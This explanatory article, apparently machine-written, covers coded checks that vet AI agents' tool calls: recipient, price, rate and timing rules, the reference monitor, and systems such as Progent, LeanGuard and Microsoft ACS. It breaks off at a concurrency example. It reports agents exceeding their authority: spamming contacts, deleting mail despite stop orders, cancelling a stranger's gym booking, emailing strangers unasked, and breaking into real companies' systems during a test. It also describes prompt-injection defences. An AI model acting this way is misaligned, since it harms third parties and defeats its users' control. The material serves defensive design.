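# Checking an AI agent's outgoing actions with coded rules, and telling the model why an action was refused

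## Where a check sits between an AI agent and the outside world

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can act on the world as well as answer questions. The model only produces text. To send an email, cancel a booking or pay a bill, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the request. A developer can add a *check*, which is code that runs before the request is carried out. The check tests each proposed call against fixed rules, such as who may receive a message or how many may go out in an hour, and either lets the call run or refuses it. The idea comes from 1970s computer security. Researchers and software companies have returned to it because agents now have access to real email accounts, phones and payment tools, and some agents have used them in ways that nobody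 asked for.

### The loop, with and without a check

The program around the model is called the *harness*. *Sapien* (2026), a Google paper by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues on a rule engine for agents, explains what the harness does on each turn. It gives the model its context: the user's task and the history of earlier tool calls with their results. The model replies with the next tool call or a statement that the task is done. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and starts another turn.

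Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to databases, file systems and outside services. Microsoft describes how an MCP call works in an April 2026 post about its own checking software. The tool server sends a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model picks one and fills in the arguments, the client program packages the request, and the server executes it. The protocol has no built-in step that checks whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time.

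A check supplies that point. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write it as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function reads records but changes nothing, and it calls no language model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. If there are several rules, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first that fails. If none fails, the tool runs exactly as the model proposed. If a rule fails, the harness doesn't run the tool and returns a refusal in place of the tool's result. The model reads the refusal on its next turn and can plan again, though how well it plans depends partly on whether the refusal includes a reason. In Microsoft's own measurements, evaluating a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond per call, far less than a call to the model takes.

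### A repair shop with five rules

Suppose that a bicycle repair shop has an agent text its customers when a bike is ready, a part is late or a job needs approval. The agent has one tool for this, send_text, which takes a phone number and the body of the message. The owner lays down five rules:

1. Texts go only to known customers, meaning numbers in the shop's customer file.
2. No more than 20 texts go out in any hour.
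3. No customer gets more than one text in 24 hours.
4. Texts go out only between 08:00 and 20:00 local time.
5. No text gives a price that differs from the recorded quote.

At 20:40 a mechanic marks a repair as finished, and the model proposes a text telling the bike's owner that the bike is ready and the bill is £85. The check finds her number in the customer file, three texts in the log for the past hour, and no earlier text to her in the past day. The call passes on those points but fails on the time of day, so the text is not sent and the model gets a refusal instead of a confirmation.

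Code can check all five rules using the call's arguments, the shop's records, the clock and the log of earlier texts. Reddy and colleagues call rules of this kind state-decidable. An assistant can be told to "be courteous", but this kind of check can't apply that instruction because it isn't state-decidable.

In early 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to his iMessage account. Boyd said it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The shop's limit of one text per person per day would have let only two messages reach the couple on the first day. The known-customers rule might have protected the contacts less, since everyone in an address book is "known" unless the owner draws up a shorter list.

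### Other safeguards that resemble a check

The owner could type the five rules into the agent's prompt. Models often follow such instructions, but an instruction is just more text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* quotes an account by Summer Yue, a security researcher at Meta, of an OpenClaw agent she had set to sort her mail. It began deleting messages and kept going while she sent it orders from her phone to stop. She suspects that the volume of mail set off compaction, in which the harness condenses older context to make room and can lose an instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent then admitted breaking the rule she had set, and wrote into its memory, as a "hard rule", that it must show a plan and get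 approval before acting. That is still only an instruction, and it is in a file that the agent can edit. A check would have been code that blocked every delete call until an approval was on record.

Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them hostile, against an agent whose only protection was written safety instructions, and reports a violation rate of 26.67 per cent on the hostile prompts. The test was small and internal, and Microsoft published it alongside a product that addresses the problem, so the exact rate should carry little weight. The result is still evidence against treating a prompt as a barrier.

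A filter on the model's final text runs too late to stop a bad action. It screens what the model tells its user, which may be a harmless summary written after the agent has texted the wrong price to forty people. The shop's price rule also checks text, but it checks the text in a call's arguments before the call runs.

Reddy and colleagues point out that reflection, in which the model reviews its own work, needs either a model that reliably corrects itself or an outside signal that something went wrong, and that a tool gives no such signal when it reports success. A model that has misread a customer's record will probably misread it again on the second pass.

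A second model can act as a judge and assess things that code cannot, such as whether a message is rude or whether it faithfully summarises a document. But this requires another model call, and the judge may rule differently on the same message on different days. It is also open to *prompt injection*, text that someone plants in material the agent reads to make the agent act for someone other than its user. Tiffany and colleagues use judges in a limited role. Their engine asks a model a narrow yes-or-no question only where code cannot express the condition, and code still enforces which tools may run, in what order and with which arguments. An attacker who fools the judge gets past only that one condition. This division seems sensible because a judge should be able to add a restriction but not lift one.

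Limits on credentials come closest to a check, because an outside service enforces them whatever the model writes. If a key permits texts but not refunds, the agent cannot use it to issue a refund. But these limits are coarse, so the same key lets the agent send any text to any number at any hour. The two safeguards work well together if the harness keeps the key and uses it only for calls that have passed the check.

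### Violations that raise no error

Some tools reject forbidden actions themselves. Reddy and colleagues describe a retail tool that cancels an order only if it is still pending. A forbidden request produces an error and changes nothing, so a check in front of the tool would only repeat the tool's own test. Reddy and colleagues focus mainly on tools that do not enforce the policy themselves. An airline's cancellation tool, for example, may test only that the reservation exists before marking it cancelled, even when the fare class or a segment already flown means the cancellation breaks the airline's policy. That policy is in a document that the model is instructed to follow but the tool cannot access.

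The result is a *silent violation*. The tool accepts any well-formed call, so the forbidden action succeeds without an error. The agent may then report, apparently sincerely, that the job is done, and an operator who reads the transcript sees nothing wrong. In the airline tests of Reddy and colleagues, most of a small model's failures were silent violations. The repair shop has the same problem, because a text-messaging service will confirm delivery of a message even if the price in it is wrong.

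Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent's account of trying to get its user into a class at an Australian gym. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list and reported that "it actually went through", which moved its user from fourth place to third. The gym's programmers should have fixed this flaw, but a rule on the agent's side allowing it to cancel only its user's own bookings would have refused the call regardless of the flaw.

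Agents have also written to strangers. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple tasks and arranged for something to go wrong, with no attacker involved. One agent had to analyse a data file on a website, but the site kept returning an error about too many requests. The agent widened its search, found the site owner's contact details and emailed the owner to ask for the file. Nobody had told it to contact anyone. The email tool was simulated, so no real person got the message, but the agent had no evident sign of this, since the tool reported that the email had been sent.

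AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, has agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. In December 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Village's own summary, reprinted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, and complaints followed. Willison traced one of the emails, a thank-you note that angered Rob Pike, back to the project. No tool had malfunctioned. A short list of permitted recipients would have stopped the emails, and a low daily limit on messages to new addresses would have stopped them more slowly.

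### When the agent is wrong about where it is

An agent acting on a mistaken belief can do the same damage as one following a bad plan. In May 2026 the outside evaluator Irregular ran a "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking test in which Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), which draws partly on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that the test environment had internet access it was not supposed to have. These two facts largely explain how the model got into the systems of three real companies. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. According to Google's security vice-president, Heather Adkins, in TechRadar's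 *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*, the model entered websites "it thought were part of the test" and stopped in all three instances.

By then the model was already inside. In the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf lists what he thinks was missing: isolation from the network, a list of permitted targets, credentials of narrow scope, and an independent authorisation check before each action. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which builds guardrails for agents, so he has an interest in the diagnosis, and he is an outsider to the test. The reported facts support him on the open network. They also suggest that the list of targets would have had to hold network addresses, which code can compare without judging whether the exercise is real. A list of company names would have let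 the model through, because the name was what misled it.

### The reference monitor and its three conditions

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, set out what such a barrier needs. It dealt with shared computers, where users with different security clearances worked on one machine, some could write their own programs, and any of them might be hostile. Its solution is based on the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and entries such as "read" or "write". A check on an agent's tool calls works the same way, but its entries can include conditions. The shop's entry, for example, is "may text this number if the hour, the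 count and the price are right" rather than just "may write".

Anderson sets three conditions:

- The mechanism must be tamper proof. If the program under control can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run while it is suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

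The report uses the HIS 635, a computer running the GCOS III operating system, to show how contemporary systems failed. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which resembles what a reference monitor does. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

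All three conditions matter in the repair shop. Suppose the agent also has a web browser, and someone has left it logged in to the messaging company's site. The agent can then send texts from a web page, and the five rules cover only one of its two ways to send them. Tiffany and colleagues explicitly assume that nothing can bypass the harness and that every call goes through their engine. Whoever installs a check has to make that assumption true. The check itself can also fail. Reddy and colleagues designed theirs to be *fail-open*, so that a call goes ahead when the check crashes. This spares users some needless refusals but leaves calls unmonitored during the crash.

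Tampering is easier to overlook, because the agent doesn't need to touch the code. If it has a tool for adding entries to the customer file, it can add any phone number and then text it without breaking the rule that limits texts to known customers. Both the customer file and the log of sent texts need protection, since an agent that can edit the log can get around the hourly limit. The shop's five rules are short enough to fit on a page or two that a person can read and test, whereas nobody can test a judge model completely.

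Even a check that meets every condition can only block actions. Tiffany and colleagues say that, in computer science terms, their engine provides safety, meaning that unauthorised calls do not run, but not liveness, meaning that the work gets done. If a planted instruction causes the agent to stop working, there is no call to refuse, and the customer never hears that her bike is ready.

The design of the tools matters as much as the rules. Tiffany and colleagues contrast two kinds of tool. One sends a given sum to a given recipient, so its arguments spell out the effect. The other runs any Python program the model writes, so a check would have to work out what the program is going to do. The shop's send_text is of the first kind. Its check has to read only a phone number and a message body, and the simplest rules test nothing else.

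## Rules about a single action: recipients and content

Three of the repair shop's rules need a clock or a log of earlier texts. For the other two, code needs only the proposed call and the shop's records to check that the recipient is a known customer and that the price is right. These two rules are the simplest to write, although each takes more steps than you might expect from its one line in the owner's list.

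### Who may receive the message

Suppose the customer file lists a number as +44 7700 900123 and the model proposes sending a text message to 07700 900 123. A program that compares the two strings finds no match and refuses a legitimate message. The check therefore has to *normalise* the numbers, or put them all into one standard form, before comparing them.

Email addresses need the same treatment. Nylas, which sells an interface for sending email from software, publishes a sample check for agents that strips spaces, converts the address to lower case and takes everything after the last @ sign as the domain. The last @ sign is the right one to use because an address can contain an earlier one inside quotation marks.

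Next the check collects everyone who would get the message. The Nylas sample joins the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields into one list and refuses the whole message if any address fails. If the harness dropped the bad address and sent the rest, it would be sending something the model did not propose, and the model would plan its next step as if the dropped recipient had been told. A group address such as "Saturday class" is one entry in the list but reaches everyone in the group, so the harness has to replace it with its members, including those of any groups inside it. If the harness can't get the list of members, it should refuse the call unless the owner has approved that group by name.

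The check then compares each recipient with two lists. It first refuses texts to any number on the *denylist*, which holds the numbers that the shop must never text, such as those of customers who have opted out. It then refuses texts to any number that isn't on the *allowlist*, which here is the customer file. The order matters because customers who have opted out are still in the customer file. If the check tested the allowlist first and stopped at the first match, they would get the text.

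| Proposed recipient | After normalising and expanding | On the denylist? | In the customer file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07700 900 123 | +447700900123 | No | Yes | Passes |
| +44 7700 900456 | +447700900456 | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| 07700 900789 | +447700900789 | No | No | Refused |
| "Saturday class" | +447700900123 and +447700900456 | The second number is | Both are | Refused |

Refusing by default protects the shop against an address the model has made up, since no denylist could contain it in advance. Nylas says that most agents in production need only one or two domains on the allowlist, their own company's and the customer's, but it gives no data. Allowing the customer's domain also lets the agent write to every mailbox at that company, but the same code works with a list of full addresses.

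An allowlist is poorly suited to jobs such as sales, where an agent has to write to new prospects whose addresses nobody has listed. Nylas advises such users to drop the domain test and rely on a volume cap and human approval. For replies, it suggests that the model write only the body and that code fill in the recipients from the message being answered. This stops a planted instruction from adding an address, but the original sender may still be untrustworthy and controls the reply-to field.

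### Whether the price is right

The shop's price rule finds each amount of money in the message body, converts it to pence and compares it with the recorded quote. If the quote is 8,500 pence and the model writes "The bill is £85", the call passes. If the model swaps the digits and writes £58, the check refuses the call.

Finding the amounts is harder than comparing them. A pattern that looks for a pound sign followed by digits will find "£85" and "£85.00" but miss "85 pounds" and "eighty-five quid". Since the rule forbids only wrong prices, a message passes if the pattern finds no price in it. The owner could refuse any message containing a number other than the quote, but that would block "ready after 17:30" and the true and useful sentence "£85, which is £20 less than we expected". These are *false blocks*, refusals of actions that the owner's policy permits.

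The check must also use the right quote. The send_text tool takes only a phone number and a body, but a customer with two bikes in the shop has two quotes, say £85 and £40. If the check accepts either amount, a message that swaps the two prices will pass. The owner can fix this by adding a job number to the tool's inputs. The check can then compare the message with that job's quote, and should refuse the message if the job has no quote on file.

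Most of the difficulty goes away if the model writes a placeholder where the price should go, the harness fills it in from the job record, and a simple rule refuses any message in which the model typed a pound sign itself. The model can still choose the rest of the wording. Neither design helps if the mechanic typed £850 into the record, because the check will then enforce the wrong price.

### Writing the rule down: AgentSpec and Progent

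A developer could write both rules as a few lines inside the program that sends the texts. Microsoft argues that rules in application code are hard to audit, reuse or move to another agent. Researchers have therefore designed small languages for writing rules separately.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present one in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. Their example concerns a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is her son, but she may also know other Bobs:

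```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that causes the program to check the rule, here a proposed transfer. The check line holds *predicates*, which are functions that return true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If a rule has several predicates, all of them must be true for it to fire. The enforcement is what happens when the rule fires. Here the program asks the user, but a rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider. The rule is easy to read because the complicated logic is inside the function is_to_family_member. Somebody still has to write that function in Python, with all the normalising and looking up that the shop's recipient rule needs.

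Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave an agent that writes and runs code 750 risky instructions, spread evenly over 25 categories. They report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe runs in over 90 per cent of cases, but the counts in their results table add up to 333 flagged out of 422 attempts to run code, or 79 per cent. The figure rises to 91 per cent if two categories in which the rules flagged nothing are left out. The researchers inspected the agent's code in those two categories and found that it did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. They also reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, run as harmless.

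With the rules on, a robot agent carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, down from 79 per cent in the worst category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average for the code and robot agents. These are good results, but the authors wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that a rule can catch a danger its author had in mind, but they are weaker evidence about dangers nobody thought of.

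Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put conditions directly on a tool's arguments. A rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, and it can carry a *fallback*, which is what the harness does instead of running a blocked call. In Progent's notation the shop's opt-out rule might read:

```
forbid send_text when { to in ["+447700900456"] },
fallback return "This customer has opted out of texts."
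```

The fallback can also end the run or hand the decision to the user. When the model proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the forbidding rules, and applies the first one whose conditions all hold. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, whereas AgentSpec runs any action that triggers no rule. If the bank in Wang and colleagues' example added a second tool for international transfers, AgentSpec would let the agent use it freely until someone wrote a rule for it, while Progent would block it until someone wrote a rule allowing it.

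Progent's conditions can compare numbers, test membership of a list and match text patterns, but they can refer only to the call's arguments and to fixed values written into the rule. A rule therefore cannot require an amount to equal the quote on file. Another program would have to write £85 into the rule and update it whenever the quote changed. AgentSpec's predicates can be any Python function, so they can query a database. Progent's narrower conditions allow a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, to compare two sets of rules and determine whether the new set allows any call that the old one blocked. No program can do this in general for rules written in arbitrary Python.

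Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent, and the agent did its real tasks about as well. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. A language model wrote the task-specific rules in these tests. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and adding human input to the rules brought the rate to zero.

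A rule should test the arguments of a tool call, as one comparison in the paper helps show. Another defence asked a model which tools a task needed and removed the others. It let more attacks through than Progent did, and the agent completed fewer of its real tasks. An agent that has to send one email needs the email tool, but an attacker can then use that tool to write to anyone. A rule on the recipient blocks this misuse while leaving the tool available.

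Progent's results are about attackers. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested how well it enforces a company's own policy, using simulated customer-service work. The agent carried out policy violations in 2.6 per cent of episodes with Progent and 2.0 per cent with no guard, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers counted violations by their own system's rules, which favours that system. The result is still plausible, because many of the violations were actions such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer, which a rule that checks only the call's arguments cannot detect.

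### When several rules apply

A single text from the shop has to satisfy several rules at once, so the owner needs to know how their answers combine. Sankar and colleagues give a formula for this in LeanGuard, their own system for checking tool calls. It sorts rules into *permits*, which put a call in an authorised class, *requirements*, which must hold as well, and *forbids*, which block a call outright. Writing P, R and F for the rules of each kind that apply to a call:

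allow ⇔ (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (R₁ and R₂ and …) and (not F₁ and not F₂ and …) and no rule failed to evaluate

The shop's rules permit a text if the number is in the customer file, require every price in the text to equal the quote, and forbid texting a customer who has opted out. A text that fails any of these rules is refused.

The check refuses by default because, when no permit applies, the first bracket of the formula is an empty "or", which counts as false. The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in a list where the first match wins. If every rule evaluates properly, a new permit can only widen what the agent may do, and a new requirement or forbid can only narrow it, so a manager who adds a broad permit ("staff numbers are fine too") can't accidentally switch off the price rule.

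Progent follows the same pattern but has only allowing and forbidding rules. A call passes if no forbidding rule holds and at least one allowing rule does. To require a condition, the rule writer must either repeat it in every allowing rule or forbid its opposite. Requirements and forbids are nearly interchangeable in LeanGuard too, since "the customer must not have opted out" has the same effect as forbidding texts to anyone who has. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the 43 tools in their customer-service tests and used no forbids.

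The last part of the formula deals with missing records. Suppose the owner keeps opt-outs in a separate file and the file fails to load. The rule requires that the customer has *not* opted out, but a carelessly written program searches an empty list, doesn't find her, and treats her as if she hasn't opted out.

| Opt-out record | "She has opted out" | "She has not opted out" | If missing counts as false | If missing counts as an error |
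|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | True | False | Refuse | Refuse |
| Says no | False | True | Allow | Allow |
| Missing | Unknown | Unknown | Allow | Refuse |

The bottom row is the dangerous one because "not" turns an absent record into permission and the program reports no error. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "could not tell" and allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error. This is stricter than ordinary logic, in which "true or unknown" is true. If one permit holds but the lookup for another fails, LeanGuard still refuses the call.

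This strictness also stops some actions that are allowed. In the customer-service tests, 72 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped broke no rule. They were stopped because the component that supplies LeanGuard's facts had failed over the precision of a price. An owner might accept an occasional needless delay to a text about a bicycle. The choice is harder when an agent's messages are urgent, and in that case a person should at least be told about the refusal.

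Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the program's decisions agree with a formal definition of the formula. The proof can't show that the rules match what the business wants, or that the records they rely on are accurate.

### What the check has to look at

A rule can use only the facts that the harness hands to it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), which WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) covered that June, is an attempt to standardise this hand-over. The specification defines eight moments at which a program can consult its rules, including the start of a session, the arrival of a user's message and the return of a tool's result. The one that matters for outgoing actions comes just before a tool call runs. According to Microsoft, the rules receive these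 pieces of information:

- the moment, here "before a tool call";
- the thing to judge, which for the shop is the phone number and message body;
- a *snapshot* of everything else that the harness knows, such as the customer's file entry, the quote, earlier calls and any approvals;
- *annotations*, which are findings that classifiers, judge models or other services have produced beforehand;
- the tool's name, with labels for how sensitive it is and what data it may handle.

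A rule can allow the call, allow it with a warning, deny it or pass it to someone else to decide. Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. One configuration file specifies a rule about recipients that is checked before a tool call, and the result is the same in Python and JavaScript programs.

The snapshot is needed because the same call can be harmless at one moment and harmful the next. Microsoft's example is an agent with permission to post in Slack. Posting a meeting summary is fine until the agent has read a confidential document, or until the group has members from outside the company. A rule that receives only the channel name and the text can't distinguish these situations.

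Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) documentation calls the system stateless, meaning that it keeps no information between calls. The program that runs the agent must supply a complete snapshot with every call and then enforce the verdict. If the snapshot omits the opt-out record, the rule can't check it. ACS refuses the action when its own processing fails, but a missing field doesn't always cause a failure. The email example is written in Rego, a common language for access rules, where "not" applied to a nonexistent field evaluates to true. A missing opt-out field therefore satisfies "not opted out" (the bottom row of the table), so a rule with that condition should also require the field to be present.

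Annotations need the same caution as any judge model's verdict. They can safely add grounds for refusal but should never supply a permit.

ACS is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them and inspects what tools return. As of April 2026, the toolkit was in public preview and, as Microsoft acknowledged, judged each call separately, so it could not yet recognise a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. Microsoft's post on ACS contains worked examples but no measurements of how often its rules are right.

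### Forwarded mail, shell commands and the wrong customer's bill

A recipient rule can guarantee that a message goes to a particular address, but it can't control who reads it there. A customer may have set her email to forward everything to an assistant at another firm. Her address is in the shop's records, so every rule passes, and someone the shop doesn't know reads her bill. The harness can't detect this from the call or the records, because the forwarding happens on her own mail server. A phone number that the network has reassigned to someone else causes the same problem. The owner can limit the damage by sending messages that reveal little, such as "Your bike is ready, please call us". Groups in the shop's own system are easier to check, because the harness can look up the current members each time and test every one.

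A recipient can also be hidden inside a shell command. If the agent can run operating system commands, a single line can send an email or upload a file, with the recipient somewhere in that string instead of in its own argument. A check can search the string for addresses, but the address may be encoded or stored in a variable or another file. Wang and colleagues face this problem with their coding agent. One of their rules checks the source code and flags any program that fetches a page from outside a list of trusted sites and prints what it finds. They acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would make the rule more accurate.

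LeanGuard instead refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on simulated business applications, it refused 5,792 calls for this reason. Almost half were general shell commands, and another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares with no stated price, which have no fixed cost to compare with a budget. Refusing every shell command whose effect is unclear is safe but makes the shell useless. The shop would do better to cut the shell off from the network, so that send_text is the only way to send anything out.

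The most likely error in an ordinary week is sending a permitted recipient somebody else's information. For example, the model texts one customer the bill for another customer's bike. Both customers are in the file, so the text passes the recipient rule. If the check looks up the quote by the recipient's phone number, it will catch the error when the two prices differ. If it uses a job number that the model supplied, the price will match and the text will go to the wrong person.

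The missing rule would compare the two arguments and require that the phone number belong to the customer who owns the job. Sankar and colleagues' retail policy has a similar rule, which requires that an order belong to the customer whose identity the agent has confirmed. Nylas has developers look for the same mistake, which it describes as the right domain but the wrong person, by running the agent for 14 days without sending anything and reading through the recipients it chose. An ownership rule is more reliable wherever the records can support one, because it checks every message, including those sent after the trial.

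These rules can check only the parts of a message that code can match to a record. The model can give the right job number and price but add a sentence about a cracked frame on another customer's bike. Fixed templates prevent this by leaving the model no room for free text, but the messages then can't answer an unusual question. None of these rules apply to the agent's direct chat replies to customers, because those replies are not tool calls. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay entirely in the agent's reply succeeded 41 per cent of the time without LeanGuard and 30 per cent with it.

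## Rules about rate, timing and earlier actions

To enforce the shop's limits of 20 texts an hour and one per customer in 24 hours, the code needs a clock and a log of what the agent has already sent. It needs only the clock to enforce the shop's sending hours. Checking a log raises problems that comparing prices doesn't, because two programs can read the log at the same moment, and a text can be on its way before anyone knows whether it arrived.

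### What counts as an hour

The simplest way to count is a *fixed window*. The program keeps a single count of texts and resets it to zero on the hour. If the agent sends 20 texts in the minute before 14:00 and 20 more in the minute after, the program allows all 40 because the two batches fall in different windows. Appwrite's *firewall rate limit strategies* describes a web example in which a limit of 100 requests a minute lets 200 through in a couple of seconds. It recommends fixed windows only as a coarse safety net, for instance against runaway scripts. Fixed windows are still common because they are simple and use few resources, according to Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*.

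The owner's rule applies "in any hour", so it needs a *sliding window*. The program stores the time of every text and counts those less than 60 minutes old. At 14:00 the first batch of 20 is still in the window, so no more texts can go out until 14:59.

Twenty stored times cost the shop nothing, but a busy web service may prefer an estimate that needs only two counts. Upstash, a database company, multiplies the previous window's count by the share of that window still within range, then adds the current count. In its example the limit is 10 a minute, the previous minute had 4 requests, and the current minute has had 5 in its first 15 seconds:

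4 × (60 − 15)/60 + 5 = 8

The result is below 10, so the next request passes. The formula assumes the earlier requests were evenly spread. If the shop sent 20 texts at 13:59, the estimate at 14:15 is 15, so the program allows five more even though the true count is already 20. If it sent them at 13:05, the true count at 14:15 is zero, but the program still allows only five more and wrongly blocks any others.

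A *token bucket* suits an owner who wants to allow a burst after a quiet period. As Upstash describes it, the bucket refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, each request removes one token, and requests fail when the bucket is empty. A bucket that holds B tokens and gains R an hour allows at most B + R texts in any hour. A bucket that holds 20 and gains 20 an hour can therefore allow up to 40 texts in an hour, about twice what the owner intended.

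| Method | What the program stores | Most texts in any hour, with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count | 40 |
| Sliding window, exact | The time of each text | 20 |
| Sliding window, estimated | Two counts | 40, but spread out |
| Token bucket, size 20, gaining 20 an hour | Tokens left and the time | About 40 |
| Token bucket, size 5, gaining 15 an hour | Tokens left and the time | 20 |

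An owner can also apply several limits at once. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide for the Redis database, describes combining limits per second, minute and hour, and rejecting any request that exceeds one of them. For an agent that sends email unsupervised, Nylas suggests starting at 50 an hour and 200 a day per mailbox. Gmail stops consumer accounts at about 500 a day, so an agent with a bug would reach the owner's limit first. Nylas tells developers to reset the count on a fixed clock, but its sample code uses a sliding window, counting the emails sent in the past 3,600 seconds. The code is the better guide on this point. It also checks the recipient before the count, so a message to a forbidden address doesn't use any of the quota.

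### The earliest permitted time

When a text fails only on timing, the agent needs to know when it could go. The *earliest permitted time* is the first moment from now on at which all the rules hold together:

t* = min { t ≥ now : every rule holds at t }

Suppose that at 19:50 the log shows 18 texts in the past hour, the oldest sent at 19:05. Two more can go immediately, which brings the count to the limit of 20. Under the rate rule, the next text could go at 20:05, when the 19:05 text is an hour old. But sending stops at 20:00, so the earliest it can go is 08:00 tomorrow. If its recipient was sent a text at 10:00 today, the 24-hour rule delays it until 10:00 tomorrow.

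It would be a mistake to work out when each rule next holds, counting from 19:50, and take the latest of those times. The sending-hours rule holds at 19:50, so the latest time is the rate rule's 20:05, when no text may go. The program has to start again from 20:05 and repeat until the time stops moving. For a customer with no earlier text today, the steps are:

| Start from | Rate rule next holds | Sending hours next hold | Customer limit next holds | Latest |
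|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:50 | 20:05 | 19:50 | 19:50 | 20:05 |
| 20:05 | 20:05 | 08:00 tomorrow | 20:05 | 08:00 tomorrow |
| 08:00 tomorrow | 08:00 | 08:00 | 08:00 | 08:00 tomorrow |

This calculation never skips a permitted time, because at least one rule fails at every moment it jumps over. It doesn't help with rules that waiting can't satisfy. A wrong price will still be wrong at 08:00, so the harness should run the calculation only for texts that pass all such rules.

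The retry time also depends on what is already in the log. If 30 texts fail one evening and the harness gives each of them 08:00, ten will fail again in the morning. Appwrite describes a similar pile-up among web clients that all retry when a fixed window resets. The harness can avoid this by counting each assigned time as a text already in the log, so that the last ten get 09:00. It still has to rerun every rule in the morning, since the customer may have opted out overnight.

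Ready-made rate limiters may report the wrong time for the next allowed action. Upstash warns that the reset time from its estimated sliding window is only the start of the next window. Suppose the shop sent 20 texts last hour and has sent two since 14:00. A third would be refused at 14:05, when the estimate is 20.3, but allowed at 14:07, when it has fallen to 19.7. The reported reset time is 15:00. If the harness includes the earliest allowed time in the reason it gives the model, it should calculate that time from the stored times.

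### Time zones and clock changes

The sending-hours rule uses "local time" without specifying whose. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, publishes a sample rule that limits messages to one Slack channel to the hours from 9 to 18, read from the server's clock with no time zone specified. Many servers run on UTC, which is an hour behind British time in summer. If the shop's rule used such a server's clock, it would allow texts from 09:00 to 21:00 British time in summer. PraisonAI blocks a message if the rule's code raises an error, but using the wrong time zone doesn't raise one.

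If a rule is meant to avoid waking people, it needs to use the customer's local time, and you can't tell where a customer is from their phone number. A local repair shop can reasonably use its own time zone, but an airline would need to record a time zone for each customer.

Clock changes cause errors because the hourly and 24-hour limits count elapsed time, while the sending-hours rule uses local clock time. British clocks go forward on the last Sunday in March. If a customer got a text at 10:00 the day before, 24 hours have passed at 11:00 on Sunday, so a program that answers "10:00 tomorrow" is an hour early. The opposite mistake is to find the next morning's start by adding 12 hours to 20:00, which gives 07:00 instead of 08:00 when the clocks go back in October.

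The usual solution is to log every time in UTC and convert to local time only for the sending-hours rule. The conversion should use a named zone such as Europe/London, because a fixed offset from UTC will be wrong for part of the year. A log in local time also can't show which of two texts came first if an agent sent both between 01:00 and 02:00 on the night in October when the clocks go back, because that hour happens twice.

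### Two workers and one remaining slot

Suppose the shop runs two copies of the agent and 19 texts have gone out in the past hour. Both copies propose a text at the same moment. Each check reads 19 in the log and passes its text, so the shop ends up sending 21.

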